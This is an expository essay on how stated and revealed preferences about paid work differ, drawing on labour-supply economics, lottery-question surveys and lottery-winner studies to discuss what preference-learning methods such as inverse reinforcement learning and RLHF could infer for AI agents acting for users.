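# Stated and Revealed Preferences About Work as a Test for Preference Learning

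## What does it mean for a machine to learn what someone wants from work?

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with inferring what people want, so that a computer system can act on it. The evidence comes from what people say, what they do and how they rate things. These often agree, as when someone using a music service says she likes jazz, listens to it and rates it highly, which makes her taste easy to infer. Preferences about paid work are harder to infer, partly because most people need the money and partly because a job that feels dull one day can be a source of pride by the end of the year.

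Suppose a woman in her forties tells an AI assistant that she longs to stop working, and asks for help planning the next few years. The assistant can also read her calendar, mail and bank statements, which show that she has worked full-time for twenty years and repeatedly turned down holidays her employer offered. What should the assistant infer about what she wants from work?

Perhaps she wants to stop working and can't afford to. Perhaps she likes her work and talks of stopping only as an idle wish. She may want a different job, or the same job under a manager who doesn't hold holidays against people. Each explanation fits the evidence, but she would need different help in each case: a savings plan, no change, a job search, or a talk with the personnel department.

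Four kinds of evidence bear on the question. A *stated preference* is what a person says they want or would choose, in a survey, an instruction or a conversation. It can depend on the *elicitation*, the procedure of asking or observing, including the wording and the permitted answers. A *revealed preference* is what an observer infers from the option a person actually chose out of their *choice set*, the options they could really have taken. *Momentary affect* is how good or bad a person feels at a given moment, for example while working at a desk. People report it on the spot or reconstruct it the next day. *Life satisfaction* is a person's overall judgement of how their life is going. A job may contribute to it even if most of the working hours are unpleasant.

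The assistant has the woman's statement and her choices. It can get the other two only by asking her, and her answers will also be in words, though they will answer a different question from "what do you want?".

Her statement is also incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as comparative, meaning that a person prefers one thing to another. "I long to stop working" doesn't say what she would prefer that to, or on what terms she would stop. She might prefer a paid-for early retirement to her job but prefer her job to living on half her income, and the statement would still be true.

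### Work as a cost

In economists' standard account, people work for the pay. In the labour-leisure model, a person divides a fixed amount of time between work and free time, and cares only about free time and what their money can buy.

CORE Econ's *Doing the best you can*, a unit of an online economics textbook, describes a student with a 70-day summer break who can earn $90 a day in a shop. Each free day costs the student $90 of spending, so the best plan is to take free days until one more is worth exactly $90 to the student. With the textbook's example preferences, the student takes 34 free days and works 36, earning $3,240.

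Now a benefactor offers the student $1,000. A free day still costs $90, so the gift adds no new incentive to work. The student takes 39 free days instead of 34. The five extra days cost $450, so consumption rises by $550 instead of the full $1,000. This is an *income effect*, the change in work or earnings caused by extra money that does not come from working.

If the gift is large enough that a person no longer needs a wage, the model predicts that they may stop working. *Labor Supply 1*, a set of university lecture slides by Neri for 2025/26, counts lottery winnings as unearned income and defines a *reservation wage* as the lowest wage at which a person would work at all. Extra unearned money raises the reservation wage because someone who can already buy most of what they want gets less out of another day's pay. The person quits once their reservation wage exceeds the wage on offer. Neri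 writes that more unearned income definitely cuts hours and can "potentially" end work altogether.

The prediction that people with enough money stop working depends on two assumptions, that people take more free time as they get richer and that a job gives them nothing except pay. The first is false for another student in CORE Econ, who works the same 36 days with or without the $1,000 gift and spends all of it. The second is false if a job also gives *non-monetary benefits*, such as status, structure to the day and purpose. Someone who quits loses these, and no windfall replaces them. So the model's arithmetic can be right even if a lottery winner keeps working. Either the prize was too small or one of the assumptions fails for that winner, and we can't tell which just from knowing that the winner stayed.

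*Marshall's economics of work* (Spencer, 2025) traces the second assumption from William Stanley Jevons, who defined work as a "pain-cost", to Philip Wicksteed, who counted the cost of work as the free time it uses up. Textbooks followed Wicksteed, partly because of the diagrams that economists adopted in the 1930s. An undated LSE blog post points out that it is odd to define the cost of work without considering the work itself. Under this approach, an hour of surgery and an hour of packing boxes have the same cost if they take up the same hour of free time.

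Alfred Marshall, whose *Principles* founded much of modern economics, disagreed. He wrote that "man rapidly degenerates unless he has some hard work to do", and gave examples of fishermen and businesspeople who worked with little regard for wages. He also thought that many of the jobs of his day damaged the people who did them. As Spencer presents him, though, Marshall's claim was mostly about what work does to people. That isn't quite the same as what they want, because work could be good for someone who would rather not do it.

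### Preference from choice alone

It is hard to check which account is right, because nobody can observe a preference directly. Nineteenth-century economists largely supposed that people pursue pleasure, and that to prefer one thing to another is to get more pleasure from it. Vilfredo Pareto objected that no one could measure pleasure accurately, and argued that economists should make do with rankings. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and proposed defining preference by choice, with no reference to mental states. He wanted to drop "the last vestiges of the utility analysis", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him.

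The proposal depends on a consistency condition. If a person buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she should not buy the other on a day when she could still afford the first. Later economists extended the condition to chains of choices. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, follows this work up to a theorem that Sydney Afriat proved in 1967. Under the theorem, an economist can construct a utility scale on which every purchase was the best the buyer could afford if and only if the finite record of purchases satisfies the extended condition.

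Inferring what people want from their choices depends on knowing what else they could have chosen. Two people may both work five days a week and have identical timesheets. But if one could have worked four days and the other's only alternative was no job at all, the first has revealed much more about how she values the fifth day.

Historians disagree about how much of the 1938 programme Samuelson believed. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, argues that the familiar picture of a young Samuelson trying to abolish utility is misleading, and that from mid-1938 he favoured a utility theory based on rankings. Economists mostly did not follow the radical version of the programme. They still thought of preferences as something in people's heads and of choices as evidence for them. This weaker idea is more useful here because it allows for choices being poor evidence of what someone prefers.

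### From choices to reward functions

Machine learning researchers arrived at a similar idea because of a practical problem. In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error, which requires a score. In chess the score can come from whether the program wins, loses or draws, but most tasks don't come with a score. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) borrows the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg, for which nobody knows quite what score to write down. Researchers call the score a *reward function*, meaning the number that a learning system assumes a person, or the system itself, is trying to maximise.

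In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. The programmer starts with a log of the situations a person was in and what the person did in each. The programmer assumes that the person was trying, perhaps with some slips, to collect as much reward as possible over time, given what they expected each action to lead to. The program then searches for a reward function under which the logged behaviour would have made sense. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call revealed preference theory "similar in spirit to IRL". The resemblance is close, since both treat what a person did as evidence of what they wanted.

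IRL is more attractive than plain imitation because a reward function also applies to situations outside the log. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Economists use closely related methods to predict the effects of policies that a country has never tried. One group inferred the preferences of Danish car buyers from their behaviour under very high car taxes, then computed what those buyers would do under lower taxes.

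A program that imitated the woman who longs to stop working would schedule another year of full-time work for her. An IRL program could forecast what she would do with an inheritance she has never had. But her log comes entirely from a life in which she needed her salary, so a reward function on which she loves her job may fit it as well as one on which she hates the job and fears poverty.

The woman's behaviour may also make a poor log, because she has had one working life and has never tried the alternative. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes the raw material as "a log of decisions made by someone who knew what they were doing", and its examples include expert helicopter pilots. Such a pilot has landed hundreds of times and can tell a good landing from a bad one.

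Chatbots learn mostly about a different sort of choice, namely which of two answers a person prefers. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers fit a reward function to people's comparisons of a model's outputs and train the model against it. In the usual sequence, as Rawat describes it, developers first train a language model on a small collection of good answers. They then show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which one each person prefers. From these comparisons a second model, the reward function, learns to give higher scores to the kind of answer people picked. Finally, the developers train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Without the penalty, the chatbot tends to end up with bad answers that happen to score well.

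A rater in this process reveals a preference between two pieces of text. If the prompt is the woman's remark about longing to stop, one answer might set out a savings plan and the other might ask what she would miss. The rater who picks between them is someone else, gives up no salary or holiday by picking, and may feel quite differently about work. Developers usually pool the picks of many such people into a single score, which, as Rawat stresses, builds in a rule about whose preferences count. Strangers' views of what makes a good reply have therefore already shaped how the assistant will answer the woman before it opens her calendar.

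### Why the question is practical now

When an assistant could only talk, a wrong guess about what someone wanted from work did limited harm, since the person could ignore the advice. By late 2026 companies are selling personal agents, programs that send mail and make purchases through accounts their users have connected. Such an agent may have access to both what a user has said about work and a record of what she has done, and it has to act on some interpretation of them. It may have to decide whether to reply to a recruiter and how warmly, how to respond when her employer offers an extra shift, or whether to put a tax refund towards early retirement or a course that leads to promotion. The agent can ask her, and it obviously should before sending a resignation letter. But if it asked about everything, she might as well do it all herself. When it doesn't ask, it needs a default, which will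 reflect a guess about whether she wants to work.

Developers have tended to treat this as finding the preference and satisfying it. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, a research brief from the Technical University of Munich, criticises the assumption that a machine that follows people's preferences also follows their values. Li also uses a term from psychology, the *attitude-behaviour gap*, for the difference between what people say they prefer and what they do.

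The claim that people say they want leisure but keep working can seem to support whichever conclusion a reader already favours. A reader who doubts what people say about work will conclude that the agent should learn from what they do, while one who thinks people are trapped in their jobs will conclude that it should learn from what they say.

But the line is a hypothesis, and it could be false in several ways. The woman may have been describing what she would do without money worries, which she had during her twenty years of employment. Her remark and her work history could then both follow from one consistent preference, if she would rather be free than work and rather work than be poor. Her remark may also depend heavily on how the assistant asked, and she might have answered differently if it had asked what she would do all day instead of working. Comparing groups can also mislead. If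 many people say they would quit, and most people who come into money do not, those who say they would quit and those who stay may be different people.

A fair test would compare what a person says she would choose with what she then chooses from the same options. By that standard, the refused holidays are better evidence than the twenty years of work. If the leave was paid, then on the textbook model she should have taken every day of it, because it gave her free time without reducing her pay. Her refusal suggests that she gets something from being at work besides the wage, unless she had reason to think that taking the leave would count against her. The assistant probably can't tell which explanation is right from her calendar, so it should ask her.

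## What do people say they would do if they did not need the money?

Researchers have asked workers about this since at least 1955, mostly by having them imagine a windfall. The *lottery question* is whether a person would go on working if they had enough money to live comfortably. The share who say they would ranges from about six in ten to nine in ten, depending on who asks, when and how. Yet in a 2026 survey, about three-quarters of workers said they would leave their jobs for a guaranteed income equal to their current pay or less. The lottery question may therefore not separate wanting to work from needing the pay as neatly as it appears to.

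### The lottery question in America

The longest series comes from the General Social Survey (GSS), a survey of American adults. Respondents imagine having "enough money to live as comfortably as you would like" for the rest of their lives, then say whether they would continue working or stop. The GSS documentation page for the question, *richwork*, lists the answers from thirty rounds between 1973 and 2024. Excluding people who didn't know or didn't answer, 69% over the whole period said they would continue.

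The share who said they would keep working peaked at 77% in 1980 and was still 72% in 2018. It fell to 62% in 2021, the lowest on record, and was 65% in 2024. It was also 65% in 1974, so the recent drop doesn't necessarily mean that Americans' attachment to work has collapsed. Small differences between years mean little, because the shares are not weighted to make the sample match the population, and with about a thousand answers in a round, chance alone can move the figure by about three points either way.

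The ten-point drop between 2018 and 2021 is too big to be chance, but the way people took the survey seems to have changed at the same time. The 2021 counts are the first to include people who "skipped on web", and the only ones with no "don't know" answers. The GSS had long relied on interviewers, and during the pandemic many people evidently answered online instead. The switch may have changed who took part and what they were willing to admit. The pandemic may also have changed how some people felt about work, and the counts can't separate these effects.

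The GSS also evidently puts the question mainly to people in work, many of whom have never been able to afford not to work. One of the answer codes is "I don't have a job", and in 1973 the question did not apply to 652 of the 1,504 respondents. Someone who came into money in 1990 and quit would probably not appear in the 1991 figures.

In August 2013, Gallup asked 1,039 employed Americans by telephone whether they would keep working if they won $10 million in the lottery. Two-thirds said they would, and 31% said they would stop (Gallup, 2013). In three earlier polls between 1997 and 2005, between 39% and 44% had said they would stop. Gallup suggested that the 2008 recession might have led people to value having a job, or that they may now draw more of their identity from work. It also suggested that $10 million might no longer seem like as much after tax and inflation.

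The GSS series gives some support to the more mundane explanation. Its question names no sum, so inflation doesn't affect it. The share who said they would continue working was 70% in both 2004 and 2012, with the recession in between. If the recession had made Americans keener to work, that share should have risen as well. The comparison is rough because the two surveys drew their samples differently, but some of the apparent love of work in the Gallup poll may be doubt about whether the prize would last.

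The figure for Israel was much higher. Harpaz (2002), in *Expressing a wish to continue or stop working*, reports that about 90% of two representative samples of the labour force, from 1981 and 1993, said they would continue. But the Israeli question was what people would do "if there were no financial reasons to carry on working", with no mention of a comfortable life or a prize. A respondent could picture much the same life as before without the money worries, while the Americans were picturing a life as comfortable as they liked. Some of the gap may be a real difference between the countries, but the questions are too different to show how much.

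In both years, Israelis who told Harpaz that work was not central to their lives, or who saw it mainly as a means to something else, were more likely to say they would stop working. We would expect this if the question measures a real attitude, even if the overall percentage who say they would stop depends on the phrasing.

### Leaving a job or leaving work?

The answer "continue working" covers both people who would stay in their current job and people who would leave it to, say, open a bakery. The fuller version of the lottery question separates them by offering three answers: stop working, continue in the same job, or continue in a different one. In *Economically Forced to Work*, Paulsen (2008) reviewed 22 surveys from 1955 to 2005. Paulsen argues that researchers kept reducing the three answers to stopping or continuing, and so overestimated people's non-financial attachment to work.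 The surveys contained plenty of evidence of discontent with particular jobs, but it drew little attention.

In Gallup's 2013 poll, about 45% of American workers said they would stay in their present job if they did not need the money, 22% would look for a new one and 31% would stop working. Two-thirds would therefore keep working, but more than half would leave their present job. Older workers mostly chose between their present job and stopping altogether, while many younger ones wanted a different job.

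Paulsen's point shows that "would you keep working?" is a poor guide to what someone wants from their current employer. It doesn't show that people dislike work, since the woman with the bakery would probably work harder than before. An agent that took a yes to mean contentment might delete recruiters' letters that a fifth of Gallup's respondents would have liked to read.

### What would it take to make people leave?

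In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) asked workers to name a price. In June and July 2026, the polling organisation More in Common surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India, of whom 7,106 were in work. Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works, supported the survey.

Each worker first considered quitting their job in return for a guaranteed income of 60% of their current salary, with benefits such as their pension kept. The offer then rose in steps of ten percentage points to 120%. A slight majority said they would leave for 80% or less, about 65% for 90% or less, and about 75% for full pay or less. One in five refused even 120%. The median price was 70% of salary among those who accepted an offer, and 80% when Jacobs counted the refusers as wanting more than 120%. Because the offers started at 60%, the survey can't show how many would have left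 for less.

Jacobs asked what share of salary workers would require to quit voluntarily. Workers would receive this income only if they left, whereas lottery winners keep the prize either way, so the two questions are hard to compare directly. It is also unclear what a worker has to leave, because Jacobs describes the choice sometimes as quitting one's current job and sometimes as leaving paid work altogether. A respondent with another career in mind could have answered very differently depending on which she understood.

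Jacobs uses a simple formula to interpret the price:

T* = M + (N_W − N_NW) / α

Here T* is the guaranteed income that would just persuade someone to leave their job, and M is their pay. N_W is the non-monetary value of being in the job, N_NW is the non-monetary value of life outside it, and α is the value they place on an extra unit of money. If work gives someone purpose or company they couldn't find elsewhere, the second term is positive and they will want more than their salary to leave.

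But the median price is 80% of salary, so for the median worker the second term is negative, at minus 20% of pay. On a salary of $60,000, that worker would give up $12,000 a year to be out of the job. This fits poorly with Jacobs's emphasis on the non-monetary value of work but doesn't refute it, because the term is the value of everything good about having the job besides pay, minus the value of everything good about not having it. A nurse may find nursing very rewarding and still value her sleep and weekends more.

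The refusers are a bigger problem for the labour-leisure model, which predicts that nobody would turn down full pay for no work, but a quarter of workers did. The offer depended on current salary, so workers expecting a rise had a reason to refuse, but this can't explain most of the refusals. If it did, young workers should have held out for the most, but Jacobs found that those under 30 asked for the least. He also found that high and low earners refused 120% at nearly the same rate, and that workers who felt sure of finding an equally good job elsewhere asked for slightly less than others. Some workers may also have doubted that anyone would guarantee them an income for life.

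Refusal was most common in India, at 29%, compared with 16% to 18% in the other three countries. The Indian respondents came from an online panel and were mostly graduates in white-collar jobs, so the figure is weak evidence about Indian workers in general.

### Why people say they work

Jacobs also asked workers how important different features of a job were to them, and sorted the workers into four profiles by the kind of feature they rated highest. The profiles are *intrinsic* (purpose, learning and contributing to society), *transactional* (pay and benefits), *community* (belonging and company) and *status* (recognition from others).

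| Profile | Share of classified workers | Refused even 120% | Median price, counting refusers | Would seek paid work or start a business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 33% | 23% | 90% | 46% |
| Transactional | 26% | 14% | 80% | 39% |
| Community | 23% | 17% | 80% | 46% |
| Status | 17% | 17% | 70% | 55% |

The last column comes from a separate question, in which workers imagined losing their job and receiving a basic income, and could pick several activities. The answers help explain why the status group asked for the least money to leave. Over half of them said they would keep earning or start a business, and Jacobs suggests that they saw the guaranteed income as security while they tried for something more prestigious. Even among transactional workers, 79% of whom chose some form of leisure, 39% would look for paid work or start a business.

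So Paulsen's warning applies in the other direction too. Some people who say they would continue working want to leave their job, and some who accept Jacobs's offer want to go on working. Neither answer alone shows how many people would like to stop working altogether.

In the table, 26% of workers are classed as working mainly for money, but that share depends heavily on how Jacobs handled ties. About 2,000 workers, nearly a third of those with a profile, gave two or three kinds of motive the same top score. Jacobs assigned each of them to the motive that fewer workers rated that highly. Workers tied at the top of the scale are therefore never assigned to pay, because more workers give the maximum score to pay and benefits than to any other motive. Someone who called both salary and purpose "very important" on every item would end up in the intrinsic group. Jacobs reports that the comparisons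 between profiles hold up without this rule.

Many more people say they work for money when the question is blunter. In YouGov's *From teachers to drivers to IT professionals*, 67% of Britons, 61% of Americans, 58% of Indians and 43% of Danes agreed that money was their main motive for working. Both surveys put Danes among the people least driven by pay, which suggests that they measured real national differences, but their overall percentages are far apart. Most people care about both money and purpose, so the share who say they work "for the money" depends on how researchers make them choose between the two.

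Workers who thought AI was likely to replace them also asked for less money to leave their jobs. Their price fell by two to four percentage points for each standard deviation increase in perceived threat. Jacobs can't tell whether the fear lowers the price or whether pessimistic people both fear AI and settle for less. But it would make sense to accept less to give up a job that might soon be worth nothing.

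### When the question is about importance

People speak much more warmly of work when they aren't asked to choose. In *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), an October survey of American adults by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, 70% of workers called paid work extremely or very important to their sense of meaning and purpose, and 64% called it that important to their personal identity. The highest figure, 81%, was for their role in their family. Pay could well explain much of that 81%, since someone whose wages cover the rent has good reason to think her job matters to her family.

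The survey also found that 65% of adults think people will lose their sense of purpose and dignity if AI makes work less meaningful. In May, the same centre's *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) had made respondents choose between two predictions. 64% expected AI to undermine people's sense of purpose by taking over most tasks, and 36% expected it to free people to find more purpose. Both results are forecasts about people in general, and a respondent can believe that most people would lose their sense of purpose without a job while being certain that she would manage.

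What people want for society also differs from what they would take for themselves. In a survey of more than 1,000 people in 60 countries, 52% preferred a world that guaranteed jobs and 39% preferred one that guaranteed an income (Time, 2026). This need not conflict with Jacobs's finding that most workers would leave their jobs if they kept their full pay. Jacobs offered a definite share of the worker's own salary, while a "guaranteed income" might be barely enough to live on. Gina Neff of Cambridge, who was not involved in the survey, told Time that people have more confidence in getting ahead through work than in an AI economy providing a stable income. Her explanation suggests that many people chose guaranteed jobs because they found that guarantee easier to believe.

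Measures of job satisfaction are no more consistent. In Jacobs's survey, 81% of respondents were satisfied with their jobs. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*, people first described what makes a job good and then judged their own by that standard, and only 26.6% said their job met it. The samples differ, but the questions also lead people to make different comparisons. A worker asked about satisfaction may compare her job with her last one or with being unemployed. After describing a good job, she compares her own with an ideal that few jobs meet.

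### Why the answers are hard to take at face value

*Social-desirability bias* is the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. Telling an interviewer that one would never work again can feel like admitting to laziness, so the bias may raise the share of respondents who say they would continue. The effect should be smaller when people answer on a screen. The fall in the GSS figure in 2021 fits that prediction, but the pandemic makes it a poor test. Social pressure can also lead people to overstate their wish to stop working, since complaining about work is a normal way to be sociable in many offices.

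The choice is also hypothetical. Jacobs points out that no respondent actually left a job, and that people may exaggerate their attachment to work when they don't have to act on their answers. They can exaggerate their readiness to leave for the same reason. A man who accepts 70% of his salary in a survey doesn't have to move to a smaller flat. *Hypothetical bias*, the gap between what people say they would do in an imagined situation and what they would do in a real one, could therefore distort the answers in either direction. Harpaz thought the answers were a fair guide because studies of American lottery winners had found that most of them kept working.

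Even sincere respondents have to predict how they would feel in a life they have never led. Few people under 60 know what ten years off work is like, so they may be picturing a longer version of the two-week holidays most of them have had.

The lottery question also doesn't offer the option of working less. CORE Econ's student responded to a gift of money by working a little less, but someone who would drop to two days a week after a lottery win has to answer "continue", the same as someone who wouldn't give up an hour. Jacobs's workers had the same difficulty. A person who wanted a four-day week at 80% of her pay could only leave completely or stay full-time, and either choice would misrepresent what she wanted.

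Asking about tasks avoids some of this. Stanford researchers asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations which parts of their jobs they would like AI to take over (Stanford, *What workers really want from AI*). Workers were glad to hand over tasks such as scheduling appointments, maintaining files and correcting errors in records. Many objected to AI doing creative work or dealing with vendors and clients. Asked how far AI should be involved, 45.2% wanted an equal partnership with it and 35.6% wanted human oversight at critical points.

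The most common reason they gave, at 69.4%, was to free up time for higher-value work, compared with 46.6% for making the job less repetitive. The question was about tasks within a job, so it naturally drew answers about doing that job better, and the answers don't show how many of these workers would rather have used the time to go home early. But they do show that people can want to drop much of their daily work and still want to keep their job. The woman who tells her assistant that she longs to stop working may be one of them. The assistant could find out by asking which parts of her week she would drop, and whether she would still want to leave if they were gone.

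## What do people do when they no longer need the money?

Most people who come into money go on working, but earn somewhat less than they otherwise would have. Economists who study lottery winners agree on this but disagree about how much less. Their best-known estimates range from 11 to 52 cents of lost earnings for each extra dollar of unearned income. Much of the gap comes from differences in what they count as a dollar of unearned income. Prizes also vary widely in size, and only the largest would let someone live comfortably without a job, as the lottery question asks people to imagine.

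### Why economists study lottery winners

Comparing people who have a lot of money with people who don't is an unreliable way to learn how money affects work. People who enjoy work tend to earn and save more, so wealthy people may work long hours because of the same taste for work that made them wealthy. Inheritances are better evidence, though heirs often expect them and can adjust their working lives years in advance.

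A lottery avoids both problems. Among people who hold the same number of tickets in the same draw, chance alone decides who wins and how much. If the winners of large prizes later work less than the winners of small ones, the money is the cause. This is close to an experiment that gives out cash at random, but with larger sums than most researchers could afford.

People who buy more lottery tickets win more often, and they may also have different attitudes to work, so a lottery isn't quite an experiment. Researchers therefore compare people who had equal chances of winning, or winners of different amounts, or this year's winners with people who will win later.

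Lottery players may also differ from everyone else, though American winners had fairly ordinary working lives before they won. Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2023), in *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, compared winners with other taxpayers of working age. Two years before winning, they earned $34,541 on average, against $33,005 for taxpayers in general, and almost the same share had a job. The winners were more often single and male.

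### What the winners did

Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote, in *Estimating the Effect of Unearned Income on Labor Earnings, Savings, and Consumption* (2001), surveyed people who had played the Massachusetts Megabucks lottery between 1984 and 1988. Their sample had 237 winners of large prizes, which the lottery paid in twenty yearly instalments and whose median total was $635,000. Another 259 players had won a single prize of at most $5,000. All of them gave the researchers access to their Social Security earnings records for the six years before and the six years after their win.

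Each dollar of yearly prize money lowered yearly earnings by about 10 cents, excluding 43 people who received more than $100,000 a year. A winner who received $30,000 a year earned about $3,000 a year less. The estimate rises to 11 cents after adjusting for the fact that the instalments stop after twenty years while the winner lives on. Men and women responded alike. Winners aged between 55 and 65 cut their earnings by a further 17 cents per dollar, which suggests that some of them retired early.

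The study's weak point is its sample, because only 42% of the winners returned the questionnaire and the response rate fell as prizes rose. Among those who responded, circumstances before the lottery predicted how much they had won, which would rarely happen if chance alone decided. After Imbens and colleagues removed the 43 biggest winners, that pattern was no longer statistically significant, so the 11-cent estimate, which excludes those winners, is more trustworthy than one that includes everybody.

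Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (2017), used Swedish government registers, which include people who don't answer surveys. They pooled data from three lotteries, which together had about 200,000 players of working age. One awarded prizes to holders of savings accounts, one sold subscriptions to raise money for the Social Democratic Party, and one was a scratch-card game in which some players won the chance to draw a prize on morning television. They compared only players with the same chances of winning, such as subscribers who held the same number of tickets in the same month. Most prizes were small, but almost 1,500 were worth more than a million kronor, or about $140,000.

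Winning a million kronor lowered a person's earnings by about 11,000 kronor a year, or 5.5% of the average. The drop came almost at once and lasted more than ten years. Winners worked an average of 1.3 fewer hours a week, and the share who were working fell by two percentage points. Shorter hours explained 81% of the fall in wages, and lower hourly pay explained most of the rest.

Dutch workers can usually change their hours without changing jobs, so we might expect lottery winners to cut back instead of quitting. Picchio, Suetens and van Ours (2015), in *Labor Supply Effects of Winning a Lottery*, found roughly this pattern among 10,871 employed subscribers to the Dutch State Lottery. A prize of €100,000 lowered earnings by €1,160 in the year after the win and by €1,770 in the third year. The drop was concentrated among people under 50. For them it was about €2,000 a year, which the researchers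 equate to working two fewer hours a week or two to three fewer weeks a year.

The Dutch study found no significant effect on whether winners had a job. But its sample contained only 83 prizes above €100,000, and only 46 of those were won early enough for the winners to be followed for three years. The third-year estimate is a fall in employment of about two percentage points, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of nearly six points to a rise of two. So the study can't show that Dutch winners were less likely to leave work than Swedish winners.

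Golosov and colleagues studied far more prizes, using tax records to follow 90,731 Americans who had won at least $30,000. The median prize was $68,000 before tax. Before the win, the winners' earnings followed the same trend as those of people who would win later. In the year after the win, their wages fell by about 10%.

For each extra dollar of unearned income in a year, winners' households earned 52 cents less and spent 58 cents more. The two add up to more than a dollar because the households also paid about 11 cents less tax on their earnings. Earnings fell by 31 cents in the poorest quarter of households and by 67 cents in the richest. This difference could arise even if richer people are no keener on leisure, because a lawyer who takes a day off loses much more pay than a cleaner who does the same. Winners in the poorest quarter were more than twice as likely as those in the richest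 to stop working altogether.

### How 11 cents and 52 cents can describe similar behaviour

Each estimate divides lost earnings by extra income, and most of the disagreement is about the extra income. Someone who wins a lump sum doesn't spend it all in one year, so a researcher has to convert it into a yearly amount. Golosov and colleagues worked out what each winner could spend every year until the age of 80 if the rest of the prize earned interest in the meantime:

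yearly income = L × [r / (1 + r)] / [1 − (1 / (1 + r))^(T − k + 1)]

Here L is the prize after tax, r is the interest rate after inflation, k is the winner's age and T is 80. They set r at 2.5%, close to the actual rate in those years.

At that rate, a $100,000 prize provides about $4,070 a year to a winner aged 44, which is about the average age. Winners' households earned about $2,340 a year less for each $100,000 won, so such a household would give up 57 cents of earnings per dollar of unearned income. (The published figure of 52 cents accounts for each winner's age.) At an interest rate of 10%, the same prize provides $9,370 a year, and the same drop in earnings is only 25 cents per dollar, even though the household's behavior hasn't changed.

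Imbens and colleagues had used a rate of 10%. They also measured prizes before tax and counted only the winner's own earnings. Golosov and colleagues changed their own method one step at a time until it matched:

| How the researchers count | American tax records | Comparison study |
|---|---|---|
| Household earnings, prize after tax, 2.5% interest | 52 cents | Sweden: 33 cents |
| Household earnings, prize before tax, 2.5% interest | 33 cents | |
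| Winner's earnings only, prize before tax, 2.5% interest | 24 cents | |
| Winner's earnings only, prize before tax, 10% interest | 13 cents | Massachusetts: 11 cents |

The first two changes are easy to defend as corrections to the Massachusetts method. Americans pay income tax on lottery prizes, so winners can't spend the full amount, and dividing by the full prize makes the response look too small. Counting only the winner leaves out spouses, who cut back on work by about a third as much as the winners did.

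The last step is less convincing. Golosov and colleagues point out that 10% was far above real interest rates, and the choice of rate affects their lump sums much more than the Massachusetts prizes, which were already paid in yearly instalments. When Cesarini and colleagues recalculated the Massachusetts result at 2%, it rose only from 11 cents to 14. At realistic interest rates, Golosov and colleagues' estimate is about 24 cents and the Massachusetts estimate about 14, so a gap of about ten cents remains.

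The size of the prizes could explain the remaining difference. In 2016 dollars, the median prize behind the 11-cent figure was $750,000, about eleven times the median in the tax records. Golosov and colleagues found that people who won less than $300,000 cut their yearly earnings by more than $5.50 for every $100 they won, while those who won over $1 million cut theirs by less than $1. Once a winner has stopped working, a bigger prize can't reduce her earnings further. Chance may also contribute, since the 11-cent figure comes from only 194 winners and has a margin of error of about six cents either way.

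### Lifetimes, taxes and countries

The Swedish results look small for another reason. Cesarini and colleagues used a model to project earnings beyond the ten years they could observe, and estimated that over the rest of their lives winners give up after-tax earnings worth about 8% of the prize on average. The figure ranged from 17% for a winner aged 20 to 4% for one aged 60, who has few years of earnings left to give up but may still be spending the prize until she is 80.

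The lifetime figure is usually lower than the yearly one, even when both describe the same behaviour. If the 44-year-old American's household earns $2,340 less every year until she retires at 65, the lost earnings add up to a little under $40,000 in today's money for each $100,000 won. That is less than 40 cents per dollar over a lifetime, compared with 57 cents in each working year. The yearly figure is more useful for predicting what she'll do next year, while the lifetime one is more useful to a government planning its pension system.

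Sweden and the United States still differ when researchers measure both in the same way. For each dollar of unearned income, household earnings before tax fall by 33 cents in Sweden and 52 cents in the United States. The two figures aren't perfectly comparable, because the Swedish one is for a winner aged 30 and depends partly on the model, while the American one is an average over all ages. But earnings also fall more in the United States when the drop is simply compared with the size of the prize, and by that measure the Dutch result is almost identical to the Swedish one.

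Taxes on earnings don't explain the difference, because the gap is wider in after-tax earnings, with 14 cents in Sweden and 41 in America. Golosov and colleagues conclude that economists shouldn't use an estimate from one country in a model of another. An assistant that learned how people respond to money from American winners would probably overestimate how much a Swedish user would cut back on work.

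So the 11-cent and 52-cent estimates don't describe two different kinds of people. In America the *income effect* is roughly half of each extra dollar for a household with a modest prize, and smaller per dollar for very large prizes. In Sweden it is about a third of each extra dollar, and nobody has convincingly explained why the two countries differ.

### What winners report

Tax records show what winners earned but not what they did with their time, so some researchers have asked them. Picchio and colleagues summarise several of these surveys. H. Roy Kaplan surveyed 576 American winners, and most did not change how they worked. One in four of the 139 who had won a million dollars or more stopped working, while nobody who had won less than $50,000 did. In a 2004 study, Arvey, Harpaz and Liao surveyed 117 American winners and also found that most kept working, though some quit or went part-time.

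In a Swedish survey of 420 lottery winners, most made no change to their working lives. Some of the others took unpaid leave, usually for less than a month. Those who reduced their hours cut them by an average of less than ten a week. Young winners who lived alone tended to take leave, while women without children at home tended to reduce their hours.

It is hard to know how far to trust the percentages. *Estimating the Effect of Unearned Income on Labor Supply, Earnings, Savings* (Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote, 1999), an earlier version of the Massachusetts study, reports that Kaplan's response rate was only about 30%. Nonresponse could bias the result in either direction. Winners who have quit and moved may be hard to find, but they also have more time to fill in a questionnaire. Some winners may not want to tell a stranger that they've stopped working, and others may not want to discuss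 their money at all.

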